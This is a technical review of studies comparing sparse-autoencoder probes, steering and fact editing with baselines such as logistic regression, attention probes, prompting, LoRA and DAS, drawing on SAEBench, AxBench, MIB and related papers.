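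Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the study, nearly made this mistake themselves. In their blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that SAEs at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose methods by validation score instead of by best test score, they could no longer tell in advance where the SAE would win.

The toolkit test can disadvantage SAEs because it adds several SAE probes at once, and each is another chance for a method to look good on validation data by luck. But Kantamneni and colleagues also compared SAE probes directly with the baselines, without selecting methods on validation data, and the SAE probes still did worse on average.

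### Plentiful data and four harder conditions

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test AUC. The researchers weren't surprised, because an SAE's encoding loses some of the information in the activation vector and an ordinary probe with plenty of data needs little help.

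They then made the tasks harder in four ways. For scarce data, they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024. For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average at any setting in either case, even though validation data favoured SAE probes on up to 40 datasets. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE.

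For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. This also made validation labels wrong, so the toolkit test no longer made sense, and they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe that used 128 latents. The fourth condition, covariate shift, changes the kind of text between training and testing. In eight tasks, the test texts were, for instance, in another language or had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression had the higher average in both conditions.

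One of the eight tasks shows how an SAE probe can fail. The probe has to detect the phrase "living room", and a single latent does this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC above 0.99. On French translations its AUC is 0.64, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. A person reading the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", would have no reason to expect this.

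The researchers also checked whether SAE probes failed on shifted data because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they had a language model rank the top eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and then removed the least relevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another but didn't help on the third. The gains were small compared with the losses from the shift, so irrelevant latents are probably not the main cause.

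The first three harder conditions gave similar results on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from another collection, although the SAE did better on a few datasets.

The scarce-data condition leaves out the common situation where examples of a concept are rare but counterexamples are plentiful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 latents, on one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of matching the number of positives, raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on detecting dishonest answers. These averages don't show whether SAE probes gained more or less than the others, but future comparisons should give the extra negatives to both SAE probes and ordinary classifiers.

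### Concepts spread over several tokens

The last token isn't always the best place to probe, since a tweet's mood, for example, may be clearest from a word near its beginning. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a dataset about bioweapons when the researchers used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. For the baseline, they likewise used the highest value of each raw activation entry, but single entries make a weak baseline, as in SAEBench's probing test.

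Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same pooling of latents and built a better baseline for it, an attention probe:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The probe learns a direction $q$ that determines which tokens count most and a direction $v$ that determines what to look for in them.

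SAE probes on the last token beat the last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and pooled SAE probes won on 19.6%. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines included the attention probe and both sides could use either pooled or last-token probes.

These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of the 46 datasets in the paper's detailed results, if leads of 0.005 or less count as ties, though the caption there gives the number of datasets as 60. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five wins, and a slightly different selection of datasets could change it noticeably.

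The paper gives most of its average differences only as charts, but the detailed results allow a calculation for these 46 datasets:

| Probe | Tokens used | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | Last | 0.934 |
| 128 SAE latents | Last | 0.919 |
| 128 SAE latents, highest activation | All | 0.924 |
| Attention probe on raw activations | All | 0.940 |

The average gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes is about 0.015 on the last token and 0.016 when both use the whole text. The gaps are small partly because many of these tasks are so easy that nearly every method scores above 0.99.

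Detecting happiness in tweets is a typical case in which the SAE probe's advantage came from comparison with a weaker baseline. The pooled SAE probe scored 0.853 and last-token logistic regression scored 0.787, but the attention probe scored 0.851, so most of the SAE's apparent benefit came from using the whole tweet instead of only the last token.

### Bad labels and telltale punctuation

SAE latents come with descriptions, so they might reveal dataset problems that an ordinary probe would hide. Kantamneni and colleagues found two promising cases.

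In the first, the task was to tell human text from text written by ChatGPT. One latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, yet it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then noticed that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space, so the latent had exposed a shortcut unrelated to writing style. But when they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

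The second case involved CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent fired on ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels. Many of the sentences it flagged, such as "He will can go", were ungrammatical but labelled grammatical. Logistic regression also revealed this kind of error. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, they disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers consulted by the dataset's creators had disagreed with 13%, so some of the extra disagreement may come from the language models.

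Here the SAE kept part of its advantage. On the sentences whose labels the language models rejected, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, and both were considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This is probably because the latent's direction was learned without labels, so the wrong labels couldn't distort it. However, all three were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so the single latent must have done worse than the others on the sentences that were labelled correctly from the start.

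Kantamneni and Engels consider this kind of work the best current case for SAEs. They found such problems much more easily with SAEs, because websites already provide descriptions of the latents. They also think their baseline could miss a shortcut that is only the second or third strongest signal, since an ordinary probe combines all the signals into one direction. They suggest a benchmark that requires people to do a lot of this work in a short time, on which SAEs might do better. The advantage is plausible, but until someone runs such a benchmark, it rests on their own experience.

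The latents also helped the researchers find weaknesses in the 113 datasets. One latent, whose description mentions mathematical and programming notation, separated news topics in three datasets with AUCs of about 0.99. The researchers think it was responding to the length of the texts. A high probing score can therefore reflect a quirk of the dataset, whether the method is an SAE or an ordinary probe.

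### Would a perfect SAE pass this test?

A commenter on the blog post gave three reasons why even a perfect SAE, with no reconstruction error and one clear latent for every feature of the model, might lose to an ordinary probe in this comparison.

All the tasks use the same layer, which the researchers picked because the baselines did best there. The model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. An ordinary probe can still detect these by combining many weakly related signals, but a probe limited to a few latents can't. Some concepts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, may have no simple representation at any layer. Others may be combinations of many simple features, which also favours a method that can use all of them. The commenter suggested running the toolkit test with every method at several layers.

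A reply in the thread conceded that using one layer favours ordinary probes somewhat, but its author would be surprised if it made a big difference. The paper doesn't resolve this, because it tests several layers only for the baselines. It does give some support to the point about combinations, because AUC rose steadily on nearly all the datasets as $k$ grew from 1 to 512. One would expect this if most of these concepts were spread over many latents, but an SAE that divides concepts badly would produce the same pattern.

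Synthetic data avoids all three problems, because each concept in it is a single direction in the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still found that their best SAE detected features less well than linear probes did, though a perfect SAE would have done at least as well. They conclude that the gap reflects a real limitation of current SAEs, not just noise in tests on language models. The choice of layer may well explain part of the gap on real tasks, but it can't explain the gap on synthetic data.

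### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt not in the training data. A monitor for a deployed model needs this ability because users will write prompts unlike the examples its developers collected. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team described as very effective and needing little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

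Marks, a co-author of SAEBench, objected to how the team framed the result. He wrote that even if an SAE broke activations into understandable parts with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those parts might not generalize to new data any better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if SAEs are good at finding concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use.

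Kantamneni and colleagues tested something close to that proposal when they removed irrelevant latents, using a language model in place of the person. Removing the latents helped only modestly, but the experiment was small, covering three tasks with eight latents each.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs which came close to the probes would have been acceptable. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because they were poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model. Another commenter expanded on the second possibility, suggesting that the model may have a concept that overlaps almost perfectly with the dataset's definition of harmful intent. A latent for that concept would reflect the model more faithfully but would be slightly worse at detecting harmful intent as the dataset defines it.

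Despite these two objections, someone who needs a detector should still use the linear probe. But because of them, a poor probing score is weaker evidence that an SAE is poor than that it is a poor tool for detection. According to the same reply, the DeepMind team's other reasons for changing priorities included SAEs' failures on other practical tasks and known defects such as absorption.

### Why other studies favour SAEs

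Some studies do find that SAE features make better classifiers. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues reported this in 2025 for several Gemma models, including on safety-related datasets. They pooled feature activations over all the tokens, whereas their neural baseline used only the last token. In some versions, they also replaced each activation with 1 or 0, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold.

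Neither pooling nor the 1-or-0 step seems to explain the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out in their critical survey that both studies tried pooling, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that the 1-or-0 step made their pooled SAE probes worse. The studies also differ in their models, datasets, classifiers and ways of selecting latents.

The survey considers it established only that the construction of the baseline matters within the Kantamneni study. Adding an attention probe there cut the SAEs' apparent advantage by more than half, with the same models and data. It is still unknown whether baseline construction also explains the positive results of Gallifant and colleagues, because nobody has repeated their experiment with a baseline that uses the whole text.

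Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a third kind of study, in which researchers train an SAE specifically for a classification task. Because the labels then shape the latents, a good result shows that such a system classifies well but gives little evidence about whether a general-purpose SAE would have helped.

To find the cause of the disagreement, the survey recommends holding the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort constant, then varying pooling, the selection of latents and the power of the classifier one at a time. It also suggests applying the same selection rules to several SAEs. If one rule improved every SAE by a similar amount, the improvement would be due to the rule rather than to any particular dictionary.

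### A comparison with the same pooling on both sides

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) meets several of these conditions, although it was written for another purpose. It studies the extremely large values that a few entries of the activation vector take at certain tokens. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE that copies this direction gets an excellent reconstruction score however poorly it reconstructs the rest. On Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

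They trained classifiers on four tasks (film reviews, news topics, product reviews and emotions), using activations from eight language models. The SAE and the ordinary probe used the same layer and texts, and both averaged over the first 64 tokens. For the SAE, they picked the latents whose firing carried the most information about the label. Kantamneni and colleagues used a different rule. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four tasks.

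| Model | Ordinary probe | 100 latents | 20 latents | 1 latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 59.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 79.2 | 77.8 | 73.7 | 55.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 56.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2 | 82.0 | 78.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.0 | 83.9 | 80.5 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 62.7 |

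The ordinary probe wins on all eight models. It beats classifiers that use 20 latents by 4.9 to 7.3 percentage points, and those that use 100 by 1.0 to 4.2 points. The selected latents do carry relevant information, since 20 latents chosen at random reach only 46 to 48% accuracy. But someone who wants a classifier small enough to read gives up about five to seven points of accuracy.

Massive activations don't explain this gap. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs and added it back afterwards, reconstruction of the rest of the activations improved (by a third on Qwen-2.5-7B), but average probing accuracy with 20 latents changed by less than one point on every model.

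The SAEs in this study had only four times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. They were trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, compared with 500 million tokens for SAEBench's own SAEs. Better SAEs might narrow the gap. The study also has no toolkit test, so it can't show whether SAE probes would have been worth adding for some individual tasks.

### What SAEBench took over as "sae-probes"

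Kantamneni and colleagues also used their tasks to compare SAEs with each other. The SAEs came from the SAEBench collection for Gemma-2-2B and covered eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better with 16 latents, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

SAEBench later adopted this use of the datasets in its sae-probes evaluation, which is much less noisy than the suite's original probing test. The score doesn't include the outside methods, and training ordinary probes for comparison requires the separate command described earlier.

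Researchers report results in a way that matches this design. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), which proposes new kinds of SAE, runs the benchmark in its standard data setting and defines the score as the test accuracy of probes on the top $k$ latents, averaged over the datasets. This score can rank SAEs, but it doesn't include the accuracy of an ordinary probe on the same tasks. Because it is an average, it also can't show whether a practitioner should have picked the SAE for particular tasks.

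## Steering, fact editing and unlearning against other ways of changing a model

Besides reading a model's activations to detect concepts, researchers want to use SAEs to change what the model does, for example by turning up one latent so that a topic enters its answers. Developers can already do this well by prompting or fine-tuning, but neither method fits the encode-and-decode format that SAEBench's software expects. AxBench (Wu et al., ICML 2025) compares SAEs with both, and with several other methods, on the same tasks.

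### Concepts from the SAEs' own labels

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE latents. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, wrote those descriptions from texts that activate each latent. AxBench uses 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, both instruction-tuned. Typical concepts are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "biographical information about a person".

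Every concept therefore comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. This helps the SAEs, because a real user might want a concept that no latent represents, and AxBench includes no such concepts. But if Neuronpedia's description of a latent is wrong, the SAE is tested on producing a concept unrelated to that latent.

The trained methods learn each concept from 144 examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini follows an instruction and works the concept into its answer. In the other half, the model to be steered answers normally. Each set costs less than one cent, so needing no labels is little advantage for SAEs when someone can put the concept into words.

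In the detection task, each method must recognise passages that contain the concept. Some of the passages without it are deliberately confusing. For instance, if the concept were banking, a confusing passage might mention a river bank.

In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while each method tries to bring in the concept. An SAE does this with the latent's direction $w$, adding a multiple of it to every activation vector:

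$$x \;\to\; x + \alpha\,w$$

Difference-in-means and linear probes steer in the same way, each using its own direction. Steering has no effect if the strength $\alpha$ is too low and makes the text incoherent if it is too high. For each concept and each of these methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then tested the best one on five others.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also produces one direction per concept, but it learns to detect and steer at the same time. During training, it changes each activation vector $x_t$ in a text to

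$$x_t + a\,w, \qquad a = \text{mean of the } k \text{ largest values of } \mathrm{ReLU}(x_s\cdot w)$$

where $s$ runs over all the tokens. Training adjusts $w$ until the changed model assigns a high probability to the example answers that contain the concept. The direction therefore has to respond to the concept and also produce it.

The other two main methods, LoRA and prompting, have no steering strength to set. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. It keeps the model's weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to some of them, using the positive examples. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the request.

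### Three ratings and a harmonic mean

GPT-4o-mini also judges the answers. It gives each one a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

In one published example, the concept was positive sentiment and the instruction was to explain natural selection. The prompted model compared evolution to a master artist chiselling a sculpture. Its response received a 1 for the concept and a 2 for each of the other two criteria, so the overall score was 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

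If the judge had found no positive sentiment, the ratings would have been 0, 2 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.33, but any zero makes the harmonic mean zero. A method therefore can't score well by ignoring the concept and answering normally, or by just repeating a word related to the concept. However, a single borderline rating can move a score from 0 to 1.5.

In AxBench, the same language model wrote the training examples and steering prompts and scored the results. It may score text that resembles its own more highly, which would help prompting and the trained methods more than SAEs. This bias could narrow or widen a small gap between methods, but it probably can't explain gaps as large as those in AxBench.

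### What AxBench found

The table gives averages over the four settings. The detection column shows AUC, and the steering column shows the score from 0 to 2. The last column shows how often a method steered better than the SAE on the same concept, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Detection | Steering | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
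| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The SAE detected concepts poorly when its latents were chosen by their Neuronpedia descriptions, with an AUC of 0.695. Using the training labels to choose the latent raised the AUC to 0.917 and closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. So the dictionary usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but Neuronpedia's description was often attached to another one. An AUC of 0.917 still isn't impressive, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

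Choosing the latent with labels didn't improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was clearer for linear probes, which were among the best at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering. A direction that distinguishes texts with a concept from texts without it doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept.

Difference-in-means steered better than the SAEs, but neither method did well. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, they scored 0.158 and 0.140 respectively. Both trailed ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting, and those gaps matter more to a practitioner. Prompting also improved with model size, from an average of 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the SAE average stayed at about 0.17.

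The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B could have been at a disadvantage because their training data came from the base model, while the test used the instruction-tuned one. But the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B were trained on data from the instruction-tuned model and did no better. The main results come from increasing the latent's activation, which gave SAEs an average score of 0.165. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, which fixes the activation at a chosen value, but the average fell to 0.088.

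Wu and colleagues suspected that Neuronpedia's labels explained at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. They wrote that the labels tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Two later papers followed up on this suspicion in different ways.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to something in the input from latents that affect the output. Descriptions based on activating texts mostly tell us what a latent responds to. For example, one latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no visible effect on the topic, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school" again and again, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 worked much better for steering and led the model to describe a girl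 with messy hair in a crowd.

To find latents of the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours when they pass it straight to the model's output layer. Then they turn the latent up strongly while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and check whether the listed tokens become likely. For the listed token that ranks highest, let $r$ be its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is

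$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The "hair" latent scores 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. Computing the score takes about six seconds per latent and needs no examples of the concept.

Arad and colleagues measured output scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The scores were close to zero in the first half of each model and rose in the last third. Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. This helps explain why choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering in AxBench.

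They then discarded latents with low output scores and ran the steering test on the rest. The table shows their Gemma-2-9B results next to the AxBench figures.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench's figure | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
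| ReFT-r1, AxBench's figure | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, AxBench's figure | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench's figure | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's SAE figures, but the unfiltered SAEs in the rerun already score much higher than those figures. Compared with these unfiltered SAEs, the strictest filter improves the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31, so most of the apparent gain at layer 31 does not come from the filter.

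Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered SAEs scored higher because the sampled instructions differed or because language-model judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the ratings in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each answer and then averages over answers, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean.

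The order of averaging can make a large difference. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench scores both answers zero, so the average is zero. If the ratings are averaged first, they become 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. Averaging first never lowers the score, so comparing the new SAE scores with AxBench's figures for the other methods favours the SAEs.

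The filtered averages cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the averages for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Some of the excluded concepts may have been hard for every method, so a fair comparison would score all the methods on the remaining concepts.

The filter could still help practitioners, because it predicts which latents are likely to work before any steering experiment. The "quiver" test in the probing study required this kind of advance knowledge. But prompting scores about twice as high as the filtered SAEs, and users have no SAE method for a concept if none of its latents pass the filter.

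In late 2025, Wu and colleagues' public leaderboard listed the filtered SAEs with an average of 0.508, covering only the two Gemma-2-9B settings. ReFT-r1 averages 0.516 on the same settings, so the two methods look about equal, though their scoring and concepts differ. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a written description of the concept, ranked first. It averaged 0.917 over two settings, where prompting averages 0.903. Steering with a vector can therefore compete with prompting on this benchmark, but the vectors that did so were trained for steering rather than taken from an SAE.

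### Relabelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with topic tags that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They looked for latents whose activity matched a tag such as "baseball".

A latent counts as predicting a tag if it fires on more than a certain fraction of a post's tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen score each pairing of a latent and a tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is:

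$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share, set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a missed post. Tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001 are dropped, and the 50 best pairs are kept.

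They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 and scored the answers using AxBench's method. On several forums, the SAE results were about level with AxBench's figures for LoRA, which are around 0.6 on this model, but prompting was still better. They also steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions and got results close to AxBench's original SAE scores, so a more generous judge is unlikely to have produced the improvement.

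The paper's full title says SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The results support this only for the weaker baselines in AxBench, such as difference-in-means, and even in those comparisons the methods were applied to different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new labels but took the figures for LoRA and the other trained methods from AxBench.

The difference in concepts matters because prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on Neuronpedia's. Jørgensen and Hansen think the model understands simple labels better. "Baseball" is also easier to work into an answer than "layout attributes in a UI design context". LoRA might well score higher on the new labels too, so testing the claim that SAEs come close to LoRA requires rerunning LoRA on the Stack Exchange labels.

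Wu and colleagues state that they selected the best steering strength in AxBench independently for every concept, for all the steering methods. The new study wrongly says that AxBench used one value for all latents, and gives its own separate choice for each latent as another reason for the improvement. AxBench used a single constant strength only when tuning the training settings, which may be the source of the confusion. The new study did tune its SAEs somewhat more carefully, trying 20 strengths instead of 14 and using 15 instructions instead of five to choose among them, which could account for a small part of the gain.

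A larger advantage comes from choosing the concepts after looking at the SAE. The SAEs have about 131,000 latents, and the procedure keeps only the best-matching pairs. The study therefore shows that some latents steer well towards concepts that people can name, but it doesn't measure how often someone who starts with a concept would find a latent for it.

The method also uses thousands of labelled posts, and someone with those labels could instead compute a difference-in-means direction or train ReFT-r1. The study includes neither comparison, although either would show whether the SAE adds anything when labels are available.

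Jørgensen and Hansen partly guarded against overfitting by tuning their settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, then testing on layer 17 and the other four forums. However, the method didn't carry over to another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they couldn't steer well with the publicly available SAEs.

The examples also show effects of steering that the scores leave out. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model with its "China" latent turned up wrote a guide to Beijing. The guide got full marks for the concept but none for following the instruction, so its overall score was zero. In another case, the model with a "cavalry" latent turned up rewrote a sentence about a chicken as one about a horse, and the language-model judge rated the concept as absent. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students gave higher ratings than the language model in some respects, but the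 trial found no clear bias against any method.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with SAEs in products and call it controlled damage to the model. They think the results matter more for research, because a label that predicts an intervention's effect probably describes the latent well.

### A score for the dictionary and its labels together

AxBench's score of 0.165 is for Gemma Scope's dictionaries combined with Neuronpedia's labels. A low score on one concept can mean that the dictionary has no suitable direction, that the label is on the wrong latent, or that the latent responds to the concept without affecting the output. The benchmark can't distinguish these causes, and each has a different remedy.

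The later results suggest that all three play a part. Choosing another latent fixed most of the problem on detection but did nothing by itself for steering, where filtering by output score helped, especially at layer 20. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the latents their method selected steered better than random ones, even with the original Neuronpedia descriptions and without the output score. So better labels don't explain the whole gain, and some latents are better for steering than others.

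Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept helped Jørgensen and Hansen but not Wu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept in AxBench, even when the best match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop poor matches. Their simpler concepts probably helped too.

The score of 0.165 is still the relevant figure for someone who looks up a latent on Neuronpedia and increases its activation, because that person gets the dictionary and the labels together. It is much less suitable as a measure of what SAEs have learned. Likewise, when a new method of selecting latents raises the score, the dictionary itself hasn't improved.

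### Steering work from August to November 2026

More recent papers on SAE steering mostly try to choose latents and strengths better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the strongest statistical association with a behaviour is not the best strategy across several steering methods and tasks. It proposes adding related latents into which the SAE may have split one concept. Its analysis finds these latents by their similarity to a linear probe's direction. Because the selection partly depends on this outside method, the probe's own direction is an obvious baseline.

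Finding the right steering strength normally takes a series of trial runs for each latent. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that measures of where a latent's direction lies relative to its neighbours in the dictionary partly predict the strength needed, with rank correlations of at most 0.55 in absolute value. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the same measures predicted whether a latent could steer at all, but not how much strength the responsive ones needed. This could save some trial runs, but prompting and LoRA don't need any.

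The work closest to a comparison with outside methods is from November. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, builds a steering vector out of many latents instead of choosing one. The method records how often each latent fires on texts of the desired kind and on texts of another kind. For latent $i$, with firing rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the difference is

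$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}{2}$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The value is zero when the latent fires equally often on both kinds of text. The method then looks for a combination of latents that would bring the sum of these differences down, using the SAE's own weights to estimate the effect of each push. It rules out latents that would move the model too far from ordinary text.

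Morise tested this by steering a model to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. Another language model judged which kind each question was. On Gemma-2-9B, the new method beat a prompt instruction on five of the seven kinds. It also beat another SAE-based method on most of the seven.

The SAE method did better against prompting here than any SAE did on AxBench, but the two tests are hard to compare. Morise's task has seven fixed targets, each with at least 10,000 example texts, while AxBench has hundreds of concepts with 144 examples each. The Gemma results also use the best score for each kind of question across many strengths and settings, as long as the text stays fluent. This favours the SAE method, since a fixed prompt has no settings to try. The main experiments also leave out a difference-in-means vector, although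 10,000 examples would be plenty to compute one.

### Editing facts about cities

Changing one fact while leaving related ones alone is a stricter test than getting a model to bring up a topic. SAEBench's RAVEL test measures this, but its main charts show only SAEs and PCA. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test about cities to several kinds of method. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who defended the use of SAEs for steering, also co-wrote *MIB*.

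As in SAEBench's version, the test copies part of the activation vector for one city into the model's run on another. Half of the questions ask about the attribute that should change, so the model should again answer about half of them correctly if the edit does nothing.

The methods differ in which part of the activation vector they copy. The simplest copies the whole vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the single-task form of SAEBench's MDAS, learns new directions from training examples. The others learn a mask that selects which existing units to copy. These units may be SAE latents, principal components or single entries of the vector (which Mueller and colleagues call neurons). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over layers.

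| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Mask on neurons | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Mask on SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Mask on PCA components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| Whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 |

The models are Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with publicly available SAEs. Averaged over the six columns, DAS scores 65%, neurons 59%, SAE latents 56% and PCA components 54%, against a starting point of 50%. In the best layer instead of the average one, SAE latents in Gemma beat neurons by one point on two of the three attributes but lose by nine points on the third.

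Raw neurons do surprisingly well here, given Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument, because the mask can select many entries together. A large enough set can carry most of an attribute even if no single entry means much alone. Neurons are therefore a much stronger baseline here than in SAEBench's probing test, which allowed only a few entries at a time.

The pattern also held on other tasks. In multiple-choice questions, one target was the position of the correct answer in the list. Accuracy on Gemma was 77% with DAS, 63% with neurons and 51% with SAE latents. In two-digit addition, the target was whether the model carries a one. No method did well, and the Gemma results were at chance, so there may be no such variable to find.

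Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper bound, but anyone who can fit a mask to SAE latents already has the labels to run DAS, as with MDAS in SAEBench. Training an SAE first gave no benefit on these tasks over using neurons directly. This comparison is even less favourable to the SAEs because both methods use the same kind of mask and the same labels, and differ only in the units being masked.

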